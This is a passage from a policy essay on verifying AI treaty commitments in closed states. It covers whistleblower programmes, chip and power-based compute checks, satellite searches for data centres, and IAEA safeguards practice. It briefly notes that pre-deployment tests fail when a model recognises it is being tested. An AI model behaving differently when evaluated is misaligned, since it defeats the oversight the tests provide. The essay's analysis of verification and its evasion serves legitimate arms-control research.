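Rewards and asylum also attract people who have nothing true to report. Baker and colleagues propose paying informants only after someone has independently confirmed their allegations. This removes most of the profit from lying, but it works less well for asylum, because a genuine witness may have to leave before anyone can check the story, and an impostor can claim the same urgency. Governments could offer temporary shelter first and decide on permanent residence later, though they would still have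 to protect people whose claims they could neither confirm nor disprove.

A few persistent people can take up a lot of an agency's time. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Staff can dismiss repetitive complaints fairly quickly when they have access to company records, but checking a report of a hidden data centre in a closed state might require satellite images, intelligence from several countries and an inspection.

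Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A violator could try to use these up by planting convincing reports about innocent sites. If 60 sites seemed equally suspicious and only one was violating the treaty, inspectors would have a one in three chance of visiting it. Verifiers can improve those odds by checking each report against other evidence before they use an inspection. American officials did too little of this checking with the Iraqi informant "Curveball".

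### Loyalty, rewards and the charge of espionage

Many insiders would stay silent even if no one threatened them. They may believe that the project protects their country, or that the other side is cheating too. Joseph Rotblat, who would later propose that citizens report their governments' nuclear violations, left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but he did not publish his reasons until 1985. A verifier should therefore not expect every troubled scientist to speak promptly.

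Leaders can make reporting feel less like betrayal. Scher suggests that they publicly tell officials and researchers to refuse orders to break the treaty and to report such orders. He gives the example of James Schlesinger, who as director of the Central Intelligence Agency in 1973 ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled almost 700 pages, which shows that staff of a secretive organisation will disclose a lot when their own chief asks. But they reported to the agency itself, which did not release the replies until 2007.

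Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign statements that it is doing no banned research. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. It might still make some people hesitate, because South Korea's undeclared laser experiments suggest that signing a false statement is harder than staying silent.

Lie detectors would be a more intrusive way to deal with loyal insiders. Scher lists research on them as an option, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He argues that even a weak signal could help interviewers decide where to ask more questions. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems justified, since a closed state could use one to find out which of its employees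 had spoken to the verifier.

Governments may reasonably object that a foreign body offering money and a new home to their scientists is recruiting spies. An intelligence service could pose as the treaty's reporting office, or use the office to identify unhappy engineers and approach them later about other secrets. Scher and colleagues leave financial rewards out of their draft and acknowledge that states might see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their country.

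Baker and colleagues answer that a formal programme differs from espionage because the inspected state has agreed to it. The two sides would define in advance what an employee may report. An engineer could say that a declared model had used more computing power than the state admitted, and describe where to find evidence, but could not hand over the model, its training data or its code. An intelligence service, by contrast, tries to hide its sources from the state and usually wants as much information as it can get.

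A government's consent to such reporting would be more convincing if it were written into domestic law. Before relying on reports from China, a verifier could ask whether China had exempted them from its state-secrets and counter-espionage laws. China could ask the United States to exempt reports from the Espionage Act in the same way. The two countries could also pay rewards from a common fund, so that neither was directly buying information from the other's citizens. A government might refuse all of these measures only because it feared espionage, but the verifier should still treat a lack of reports from that government's employees as weaker evidence of compliance.

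## What AI commitments can be verified without a free press

If engineers in a closed state are afraid to talk, a verifier has to rely on evidence from chips, buildings, electricity use and inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects. Three monitor equipment, using security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work.

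A closed government can do the most damage to verification methods that depend on people, because it can watch or frighten them. Verifiers could also start using these methods soonest. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but in July 2025 they wrote that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for monitoring equipment. Evidence from equipment depends least on openness, but verifiers cannot yet collect most of it.

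### A cap on training at declared data centres

Suppose a state has declared a data centre and says it has reported every calculation the chips there performed. The verifier has to confirm that the report is accurate and complete.

Security features in the chips could help with both. With secure boot, a chip won't start unless its software has an approved digital signature. With Confidential Computing, a chip seals off part of itself so that its owner can't see or alter the work inside, and it can sign a record of the software it is running. A verifier could compare such records with the state's report. Some versions of these features are already common, and Baker and colleagues think chips could ultimately give a verifier the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But the verifier also has to trust whoever made the chip, and the United States and China may not trust each other's chips.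 Engineers still need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Insecure chips might have to be replaced.

Network taps avoid some of this problem because they sit outside the chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. A tap that both sides have inspected could copy this traffic and check whether it matches the reported work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the reported calculation.

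The third method combines power meters with re-running. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks some intervals at random and repeats the calculation between one copy and the next, on a small computing cluster that both sides guard. Suppose the state has lied about 5 per cent of the intervals. If the verifier repeats *n* of them and recognises every false one, the chance of catching at least one lie is

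1 − 0.95^*n*

If a state has lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, a verifier that repeats 60 of them at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. If the state has lied about only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the verifier must repeat about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent. These odds are the same in a dictatorship as in a democracy. However, the verifier may not recognise every false interval it repeats. Baker and colleagues list the detection of code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem, and honest repetitions can also differ slightly.

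Re-running checks only the calculations in the report. To find out whether the report is complete, the verifier compares the total reported work with what the chips could have done, estimated from the power they drew. If 10,000 H100 chips ran at half their peak rate, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. A 4 per cent error in the comparison would then leave about 10^24 operations unexplained, enough for a whole training run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The same error would hardly matter under a looser cap. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations, which the same chips would need about three years to reach.

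The sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and jointly guarded clusters all still need to be developed further or built. Baker and colleagues expected states could probably get around the equipment-based methods until researchers made substantial progress. A year later, in June 2026, Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that would first need significant research and development.

These methods can work without journalists or whistleblowers, but only if the government lets inspectors install equipment and keep it running. Iran showed how quickly a state can withdraw that permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a cruder fallback if monitoring leaves doubts, in which inspectors could switch the chips off and verify that they stay off, or shut down the whole site. Inspecting an idle site would reveal few secrets, which might suit a suspicious government, but shutting down 10,000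 H100s would leave roughly $300 million worth of chips unused.

### What pessimistic assumptions leave out

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which agreements states could verify under difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would rapidly increase what a given amount of computing could achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work without exposing it.

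On those assumptions, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data centre computations were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put specialised verification hardware in data centres and set up another data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without seeing each other's secrets. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years.

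None of these assumptions involves a free press. Harack and colleagues designed their methods for governments that want to keep secrets, so their conclusion suggests that a closed state could prove what it did at declared sites. That conclusion is still a judgement about what engineers could build, and nobody has tested such a system against a government determined to cheat. The assumption about small data centres also makes a separate problem worse, because verifiers have to find small sites too if those can contribute to a forbidden training run.

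### Tests before deployment

Verifiers could use much of the same equipment to check compliance with a rule that developers must test their models before deployment. They would take a digital fingerprint of the tested model, then check that the chips serving users were running a model with the same fingerprint. The tests are a weak point in any country because, as Scher notes, researchers lack evaluation techniques that remain reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested.

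A public release of an AI model is hard to hide, even in a closed state. Foreigners who can use the model can tell that it exists and repeat some of the tests themselves. They can't do either when a ministry or an army uses an untested model internally. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the ministry or army might not need a large data centre.

Verifiers could require chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this idea to the digital locks that publishers put on films and software, which have a poor record. Software could also screen what people ask models to do and what the models produce. Many AI companies already screen for prohibited uses, but Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers every chip.

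An employee or reporter could reveal a secret deployment that this equipment misses. A closed government therefore makes commitments only slightly harder to verify for products on public sale, but potentially much harder for military and internal systems, although open societies also keep much of their military work secret.

### Tracing chips instead of buildings

One way to look for hidden data centres is to trace AI chips to their owners. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch has traced all but about 4.5 million to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each,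 and any one of those sites could be used to break a strict cap on training.

Much of this evidence comes from the seller. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips partly from Nvidia's revenue disclosures and partly from financial analysts' reports. A closed government can't censor an American company's accounts. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and other distributors, so its accounts don't always show where the chips end up.

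Verifiers also benefit from how few companies supply the advanced AI chip industry. Only two South Korean companies and one American company make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. One Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC does most of the specialised packaging. If inspectors tracked every new chip from these factories to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to remain possible for some years. It relies on access to factories in open societies, so it might work even if the buyer's country was closed.

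China's own chips are harder for a foreign verifier to track, because they are made inside the country being checked. For now they are a small share of the total. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an Epoch estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as those Nvidia ships. As that share grows, foreign suppliers' records will cover less of China's capacity.

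### How small a data centre satellites can find

Satellites can observe a state's data centres without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building with the same floor area. Smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so they are much harder to identify.

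The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies satellite images. The software identified every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are very little evidence about where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the ones they publish.

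Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. Even large sites can be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

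Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. A power company could notice a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount because it missed some Chinese and company-owned sites. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The verifier would also need the power company to share its records, which in a closed state would require the government's permission.

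All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They did not fully investigate deliberate concealment, and they say it is very uncertain what a determined state could hide. A verifier that relied only on satellites could therefore be fairly confident that a closed state had no enormous hidden site, but much less confident that it had no smaller site still big enough to break a strict treaty.

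Some people have worried that a state could hide a data centre under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that heat sensors would probably miss a running data centre there, except in shallow, calm water. Listening devices would do slightly better but might not reveal what was making the noise. Satellites would be most likely to detect one during construction and maintenance, by observing shipyards and cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues consider the sea a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised site on land.

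### What outsiders learn in the United States

Outsiders have many more public records in the United States. For example, an article in The New York Times first alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county and found buildings that resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

Local permits often include details that images don't, and many American local governments post these permits online. A data centre usually needs an air quality permit, for example, because its backup generators burn diesel. Epoch compared six estimates of power capacity for a data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. When several sources agree this closely, an error or false claim in one of them matters less.

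404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains that state and local laws vary and that some construction information isn't public, even in the United States. Contracts for renting chips are often secret, so Epoch may know where a data centre is without knowing who uses it. Developers also withhold information about their models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40 per cent of the leading models it examined.

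### What outsiders learned at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can find out in a closed state. It estimates that in November 2026 the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents and had 170 megawatts of power for its computers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site near Memphis.

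The researchers pieced together most of the site's history from satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was running, which the researchers could tell from blurred colours over moving cooling fans. Another was running by May 2026, with cars parked outside, and a third by August. To estimate power, they counted and measured the cooling units. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that they compared the result with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

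The researchers could see cooling equipment but not chips. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it had installed, allowing for a delay between sale and use. They also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were occupied, a rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area. If every rack were occupied, the same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. A government that wanted to mislead outsiders would find it much easier to change a published occupancy rate than to hide a row of cooling towers.

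Chinese officials had also published a surprising amount of information. A local announcement that another building had passed a completion check in September 2026 helped Epoch predict when it would open. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) cites the local authorities' count of 62 data centre projects in the New Area, with about 150,000 petaflops of computing power in operation, nearly all of it for AI. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second.

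These official figures are hard to check. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's site alone is equivalent to 160,000 petaflops, slightly more than the official total for the whole area. The two figures may not conflict, because chips perform fewer operations a second when they use more precise numbers, and the official total may count operations at a higher precision than Epoch's estimate does. A treaty inspector could ask the officials which precision they used, but a newspaper reader has to guess.

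Local governments in China publicise data centres to attract investment. They could stop if a treaty made the information incriminating, and journalists there would have little power to obtain it. American companies could also stop volunteering information, but they would still have to apply for permits, and a local government couldn't easily remove every public record without someone noticing.

### Separating openness from effort

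Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out* counted only three Chinese sites among the 86, and attributed this to the limits of open sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had put China's share of recorded AI supercomputer performance at about 15 per cent, against about 75 per cent for the United States.

However, coverage also depends on how hard people look. In November 2025 Epoch estimated that its database included 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 its estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 per cent. The estimate rose because Epoch expanded its research and the industry kept building very large sites, which are easier to find, rather than because the world had become much more open.

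Effort doesn't explain everything either. Epoch accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced, and it still had only three in China. But it mainly looks for the largest data centres, and Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. Researchers who read only English would also miss some evidence. Hugging Face found that some information about the chips behind Chinese models appeared only in Chinese-language announcements.

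Foreigners can still learn a lot by visiting. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis toured an AI site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in September 2026 and saw its electrical equipment running. The two internet companies that would use the site were not named. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports that CNN journalists in the same city spoke to shopkeepers and restaurant owners near the building sites and found none of the public opposition to data centres that makes headlines in the United States. Such opposition can help a verifier, because angry neighbours take photographs, attend hearings and go to court.

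Nobody has run a fair test, which would give two equally skilled teams the same time and money to map a region of each country, then compare their results with a trusted list of every site. The existing evidence suggests that more effort can make up for much of China's secrecy in finding out whether a very large building exists and roughly how much power it uses. Effort probably makes up less for missing permits, which show what a company plans to build, or for missing reports of who is using the chips.

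Estimates of China's total compute are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to foreign chips. It described the figure as correct only to within a factor of ten, mainly because outsiders know so little about smuggling and remote access.

A second ChinaTalk estimate reached almost the same total by adding up how much computing Chinese AI services and training would need. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the calculation assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. The author considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give a total of between 1.9 and 5.6 million. By October the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, put China's capacity at 4.6 million H100-equivalents,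 including foreign chips it uses remotely, according to ServerNews. Some of the increase since April may be real growth, but with totals this uncertain, a verifier could not find 10,000 missing chips by subtracting the chips at known sites.

### Research that leaves little trace

A ban on research is the hardest commitment to verify from outside. Many of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak rate could perform that many operations in about a day and a half. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin to monitor training at ten times that amount and would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so someone could carry out many forbidden experiments on permitted equipment. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

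Experiments that use more chips are easier to detect, and researchers eventually need to run them because many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model. A violator might develop a new algorithm in secret and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Scher proposes that reviewers check the code of training runs on such clusters for unpublished methods. This would make secretly developed algorithms harder to use at scale, but it would not reveal experiments on hidden chips.

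Known AI laboratories would be easier to check, even in a closed state, if it admitted inspectors. Automated reviewers could read the laboratories' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher also suggests permanently stationing auditors in the most important laboratories, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. Verifiers could test models for sudden improvements that permitted research and computing couldn't explain. Such an improvement could justify an investigation, but researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities accurately enough to treat it as proof of a violation.

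Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Neither requires the project to occupy a large building, but intelligence agencies may find a small team hard to identify and may be unwilling to share their evidence with other governments.

Inspectors with a search warrant might also find evidence, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments. Scher suggests having an international judge, appointed with the inspected state's consent, approve warrants. That would matter more in a closed state, whose own judges might refuse any search the government opposed. But the verifier would still need a reason to search a particular office, and fewer people in a closed state can safely provide that reason.

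An AI inspectorate could look for leads in published papers, as the IAEA already does for signs of undeclared nuclear work. This would work better against careless or defiant researchers than against a secret state project. A ban might also make the literature less informative everywhere if it adopted Scher's proposal that high-risk laboratories submit their work for review before publication. The United States already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, so even an open society can keep a whole field of research out of its journals.

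Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls the estimate speculative. It applies best to companies and universities that fear prosecution, since a government would not prosecute researchers for working on its own secret project.

Automation could gradually make open states almost as hard to check as closed ones, if AI systems replaced most of the people who might report a violation. Verifiers would then depend even more on finding small data centres.

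### What a verifier would lose

The table assumes that the closed state admits inspectors to its declared sites. If the state refuses, the verifier loses most of the evidence about those sites, whether or not the country has a free press.

| Commitment | Main evidence | Loss if the inspected state is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chip records, network taps, power readings and re-run samples | Small at declared sites once the equipment works; larger until then, because verifiers rely more on staff |
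| Tests before deployment | Repeated tests and digital fingerprints of models | Small for public releases; large for secret military or internal use |
| No undeclared data centres | Satellite images, chip sales and factory records | Small for very large sites; large for sites that are small or deliberately hidden |
| No banned research | Insiders, intelligence, and code reviews at known laboratories | Large for covert projects; moderate at known laboratories |

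## How treaties and inspectorates have treated political openness

The main arms control treaties don't base membership or the frequency of inspections on political openness, though a treaty could do so if closed states are harder to check on some commitments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are open to any state, whatever its form of government, and both have had dictatorships as members. The nearest thing to a precedent is the IAEA's "State-level concept", under which the agency adjusts its inspections to each country. It has caused years of argument, even though political openness is not a factor in those adjustments.

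### How the IAEA adjusts its inspections

The IAEA used to plan inspections facility by facility. It based their frequency on the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material in it, and gave little thought to the rest of the country. Because it had failed to detect Iraq's secret programme, the agency decided to consider each state as a whole. It began writing plans for individual states in 2001, and by 2014 it had them for 53. All 53 had the Additional Protocol in force, and the agency had already concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

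The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains how the agency plans its inspections of a state. Planners first list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb, then decide what inspectors would need to detect along each route. For example, a country that has only a reactor could remove used fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. Inspectors would look for signs of such a plant, perhaps by taking samples at research institutes and reading about the country's research. The agency says this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to build a bomb.

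Six "State-specific factors" then influence the plan and the number of inspections. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives examples of what the agency considers under each.

| Factor | What the agency considers |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion | Whether the Additional Protocol is in force, and whether the agency has found all material to be in peaceful use |
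| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, materials, research, trade, and the ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants |
| National or regional accounting system | Quality of records, the state's own inspections and measuring equipment |
| Ability to use certain inspection methods | Whether remote monitoring or unannounced inspections are possible |
| Cooperation with the agency | Prompt and complete reports, access, visas, and answers to questions |
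| The agency's past experience in the state | Unresolved discrepancies, delayed samples, power cuts and local security |

These factors measure capability and cooperation. None concerns elections, courts, newspapers or the treatment of whistleblowers, and the agency says it excludes "political or other extraneous considerations". A dictatorship that files its reports and issues visas on time could do well on the cooperation factor. South Korea, a democracy, would have done badly on it when it twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre.

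Openness can still affect inspections indirectly. The agency compares each state's declarations with scientific publications and other public sources, and a country with a free press and active universities produces more of these. Having more public sources doesn't necessarily lead to fewer inspections. South Korea had to explain its chemical enrichment tests after the agency noticed something in open sources. A state that published nothing might never have been asked about them.

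### Russia's objection

In September 2012 Russia asked the agency for a list of the factors because it feared the results would be subjective, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The Carnegie Endowment (2014) adds that Russia in particular questioned whether information from third parties would bias the system.

Russia's ambassador, Berdennikov (2014), argued in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that under the old system, facilities of the same type faced the same checks in all states with the same legal obligations, "regardless of their affiliation or political system". He considered two of the new factors, cooperation and past experience, subjective because they depend on the opinions of the agency's staff. He thought a third, "related technical capabilities", could mean almost anything. He also argued that because the agency had given only examples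 of what each factor covers, it could add others without asking its governing board.

Two months before the speech, the agency had sent its members a detailed defence, arguing that the factors rest on facts, many of which it can check against the safeguards agreement. For example, the agreement sets deadlines for reports, so anyone can see whether a state met them. The agency also promised to use uniform procedures and said it did not aim to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

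This answers only part of the objection. Even when a report is clearly late, the agency must judge how many extra inspections that deserves, and its internal plans are not public. Russia is not alone in seeing the risk. *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG’s 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, warns that the method could divide countries into "good" and "suspect" ones, and that politics could influence which countries are considered suspect. But fixed rules also have drawbacks, as Iraq had shown.

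Berdennikov's second complaint matters more for whistleblowers. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections, defend that information in open debate at the board, and disregard anything a third party had not submitted officially and openly. Otherwise, he warned, interested parties could plant false allegations, and intelligence services could use inspectors to check their own secret reports. Iraq gave him good reason for both concerns. But his rule would also exclude a report from an engineer who could only make it anonymously.

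A less drastic rule would let inspectors use an anonymous report to decide where to look, but not as proof. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, takes roughly this view of intelligence in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. He says that because the agency can't independently verify intelligence, it may use intelligence to ask questions but needs further evidence to do more. He adds that the State-level approach became entangled in the rivalry between Washington and Moscow because much of its momentum came from the United States.

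The argument continued at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the State-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the board receives a comprehensive report and makes a decision. If late paperwork and visas can cause a dispute this long, an AI inspectorate that openly graded countries on press freedom should expect a worse one.

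### The clause missing from the nuclear ban treaty

Some treaty drafts have come closer to giving openness a formal role by protecting citizens who report violations. In campaigners' model convention for abolishing nuclear weapons, these protections include a right to asylum, according to Countercurrents. A United Nations working group also listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures before negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began in 2017.

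During those negotiations, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, proposed a "Rotblat clause", named after the physicist who had argued for one in the 1990s. Each member would pass laws requiring all citizens to report possible violations and protecting those who did. Mian and colleagues thought this would be especially useful for exposing weapons research, which inspectors of nuclear material may miss.

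The negotiators adopted the treaty that July without the clause. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records that they did not agree to it but does not explain why. The countries with nuclear weapons stayed away from the talks, so they cannot have voted the clause down.

One plausible explanation is that the negotiators were leaving out most of the details of verification. The May 2017 draft did not require members to adopt the Additional Protocol, although Sweden and Switzerland had wanted it to, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft*. The conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez, said that matters such as inspections and declarations could be settled only with nuclear-armed states. Her list of these matters, quoted in *Fit for Purpose* (Patton, Philippe and Mian, 2019), does not include citizen reporting. Her reasoning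 also does not apply well to the clause, since a country without nuclear weapons could protect its own whistleblowers without waiting for other states.

Timing may also have mattered, since Mian and colleagues published their article in June, after the draft was out, and the final round lasted about three weeks. Some governments may have disliked the idea of their citizens reporting on them to outsiders. Without a record of the discussion, the omission is weak evidence that states would reject such a clause in an AI treaty.

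States do sometimes accept a duty like this. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an environmental treaty whose members are mostly European, gives the public rights to environmental information and forbids governments to punish people for using them. In 2021 its members decided to suspend some of Belarus's rights under the treaty after the Belarusian government closed an environmental group, Ecohome. Belarus left the convention the following year. The members could identify and respond to the breach, but they could not make a closed government comply.

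### Openness as a condition of entry

An AI treaty could admit only states with independent media and legal protection for whistleblowers. This would provide the widest range of information, because reporters, courts and insiders in every member country could reveal violations of any of the four commitments, including ways of cheating that the drafters had not foreseen. But a closed state could not join by offering a substitute, such as extra inspections, because openness would then no longer be a condition of entry.

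The obvious drawback is that the treaty would probably exclude China. Scher and colleagues consider China and the United States essential to any agreement because most leading AI developers are there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A treaty that China could not join might therefore delay the most dangerous systems by only six months, while its members gave up their lead.

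Supporters of an entry condition can reply that a member whose compliance nobody can verify adds little. It could sign the treaty, continue the prohibited work in secret and overtake the members that kept their promises. It would also gain a vote in the treaty's institutions and might learn from inspections abroad. Including such a state could be worse than leaving it out, because governments that believe a rival has stopped the prohibited work may watch it less closely.

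This reply is much stronger for a ban on research than for a ban on very large undeclared data centres, because some activities in a closed state are harder to check than others. It also sets too high a standard, since in Coe and Vaynman's model detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating.

Treaty membership also gives inspectors a right to enter, so excluding a closed state leaves the verifier with only the satellites and spies it would have had without a treaty. North Korea would have failed any test of openness when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. If it had been excluded, inspectors would have had no right to take the dust samples that contradicted its declaration in 1992. A similar test would have kept the Soviet Union out of the INF Treaty.

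Making political openness a condition of joining an AI treaty is unlikely to persuade China to open up, though the condition might still be worthwhile if it did. A government that regards a free press as a threat to its survival probably won't accept one in order to join, especially if it can continue developing AI outside the treaty. Bohr and Rotblat hoped that treaties could encourage openness, but they didn't propose to exclude countries until they had achieved it.

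### Openness as a reason for fewer inspections

A treaty could also admit every state but send fewer inspectors to the open ones. This adds no new information about an open state, because its journalists and insiders would be there anyway. It lets the verifier use the information they already provide and move inspectors to places where a violation is less likely to leak.

A rough calculation shows how large the adjustment might be. Suppose again that a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a violation, and that any violation would have a 60 per cent chance of leaking within the year in an open state and a 10 per cent chance in a closed one. Suppose also that each inspection independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation if there is one. After a year without leaks, the verifier would need 8 clean inspections in the open state and 16 in the closed one to lower its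 estimate of the chance of a violation to 2 per cent.

A closed state could offer extra inspections, or accept resident inspectors, more sensors or shorter notice before inspections. It could then make up for its lack of openness without changing its political system, which is the main advantage of this approach over making openness a condition of entry.

But the extra inspections would fall on the government that finds them most threatening, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. China might well refuse a treaty that sent twice as many inspectors to its data centres as to American ones. Someone would also have to measure openness. The best-known rankings come from Western organisations, such as Freedom House in the United States and Reporters Without Borders in France, so Russia's complaint about bias would be much stronger here.

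These rankings also give each country a general score, which may be a poor guide to how likely a particular violation is to come to light, as with Israel's censorship of nuclear news. A fairer system would adjust inspections separately for each commitment and count every source of evidence, but it would still depend on leak rates that nobody has measured.

### A duty to protect people who report violations

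The narrowest openness requirement would oblige every member to protect people who report violations of the AI treaty itself. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues imposes such a duty. A government could accept it without allowing opposition newspapers or holding elections, and it would apply equally to the United States and China.

A duty to protect whistleblowers would provide less information than a free press, mainly testimony from insiders about skipped tests and forbidden experiments. If a closed state refused the duty, it could instead send all relevant staff to regular interviews in a building the verifier controls, or let auditors work permanently in its main laboratories. Neither would fully replace a willing informant, because the state would still choose which people and laboratories to declare.

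Drafters should probably leave out the other half of the Rotblat clause, the obligation on citizens to report. It might encourage hesitant employees to come forward in an open state, but it would give police in a closed state a new offence to threaten anyone who had worked near a suspected violation. A duty that binds only the government would carry less of this danger.

To protect whistleblowers, both sides would have to change their secrecy laws and accept some risk of espionage. The greater difficulty is that engineers in a closed state may not trust the protection, so their silence would be little evidence of compliance. The protection would therefore justify fewer inspections only after people had relied on it and come to no harm, which could take years.

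### When an open state becomes less open

All three roles depend on the verifier knowing how open a state is, but that openness can change after the state joins. In 1992 Russian citizens could help Meselson's team trace the anthrax in Sverdlovsk. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Anyone who helped a similar investigation of a military laboratory today would take a much greater risk.

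The United States has changed too. Reporters Without Borders ranked it 17th in its first press freedom index, in 2002, and 57th in 2025, though the ranks are not strictly comparable because the organisation has since changed its methods and added countries. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. Even if the search never leads to a charge against her, officials may hesitate to contact journalists.

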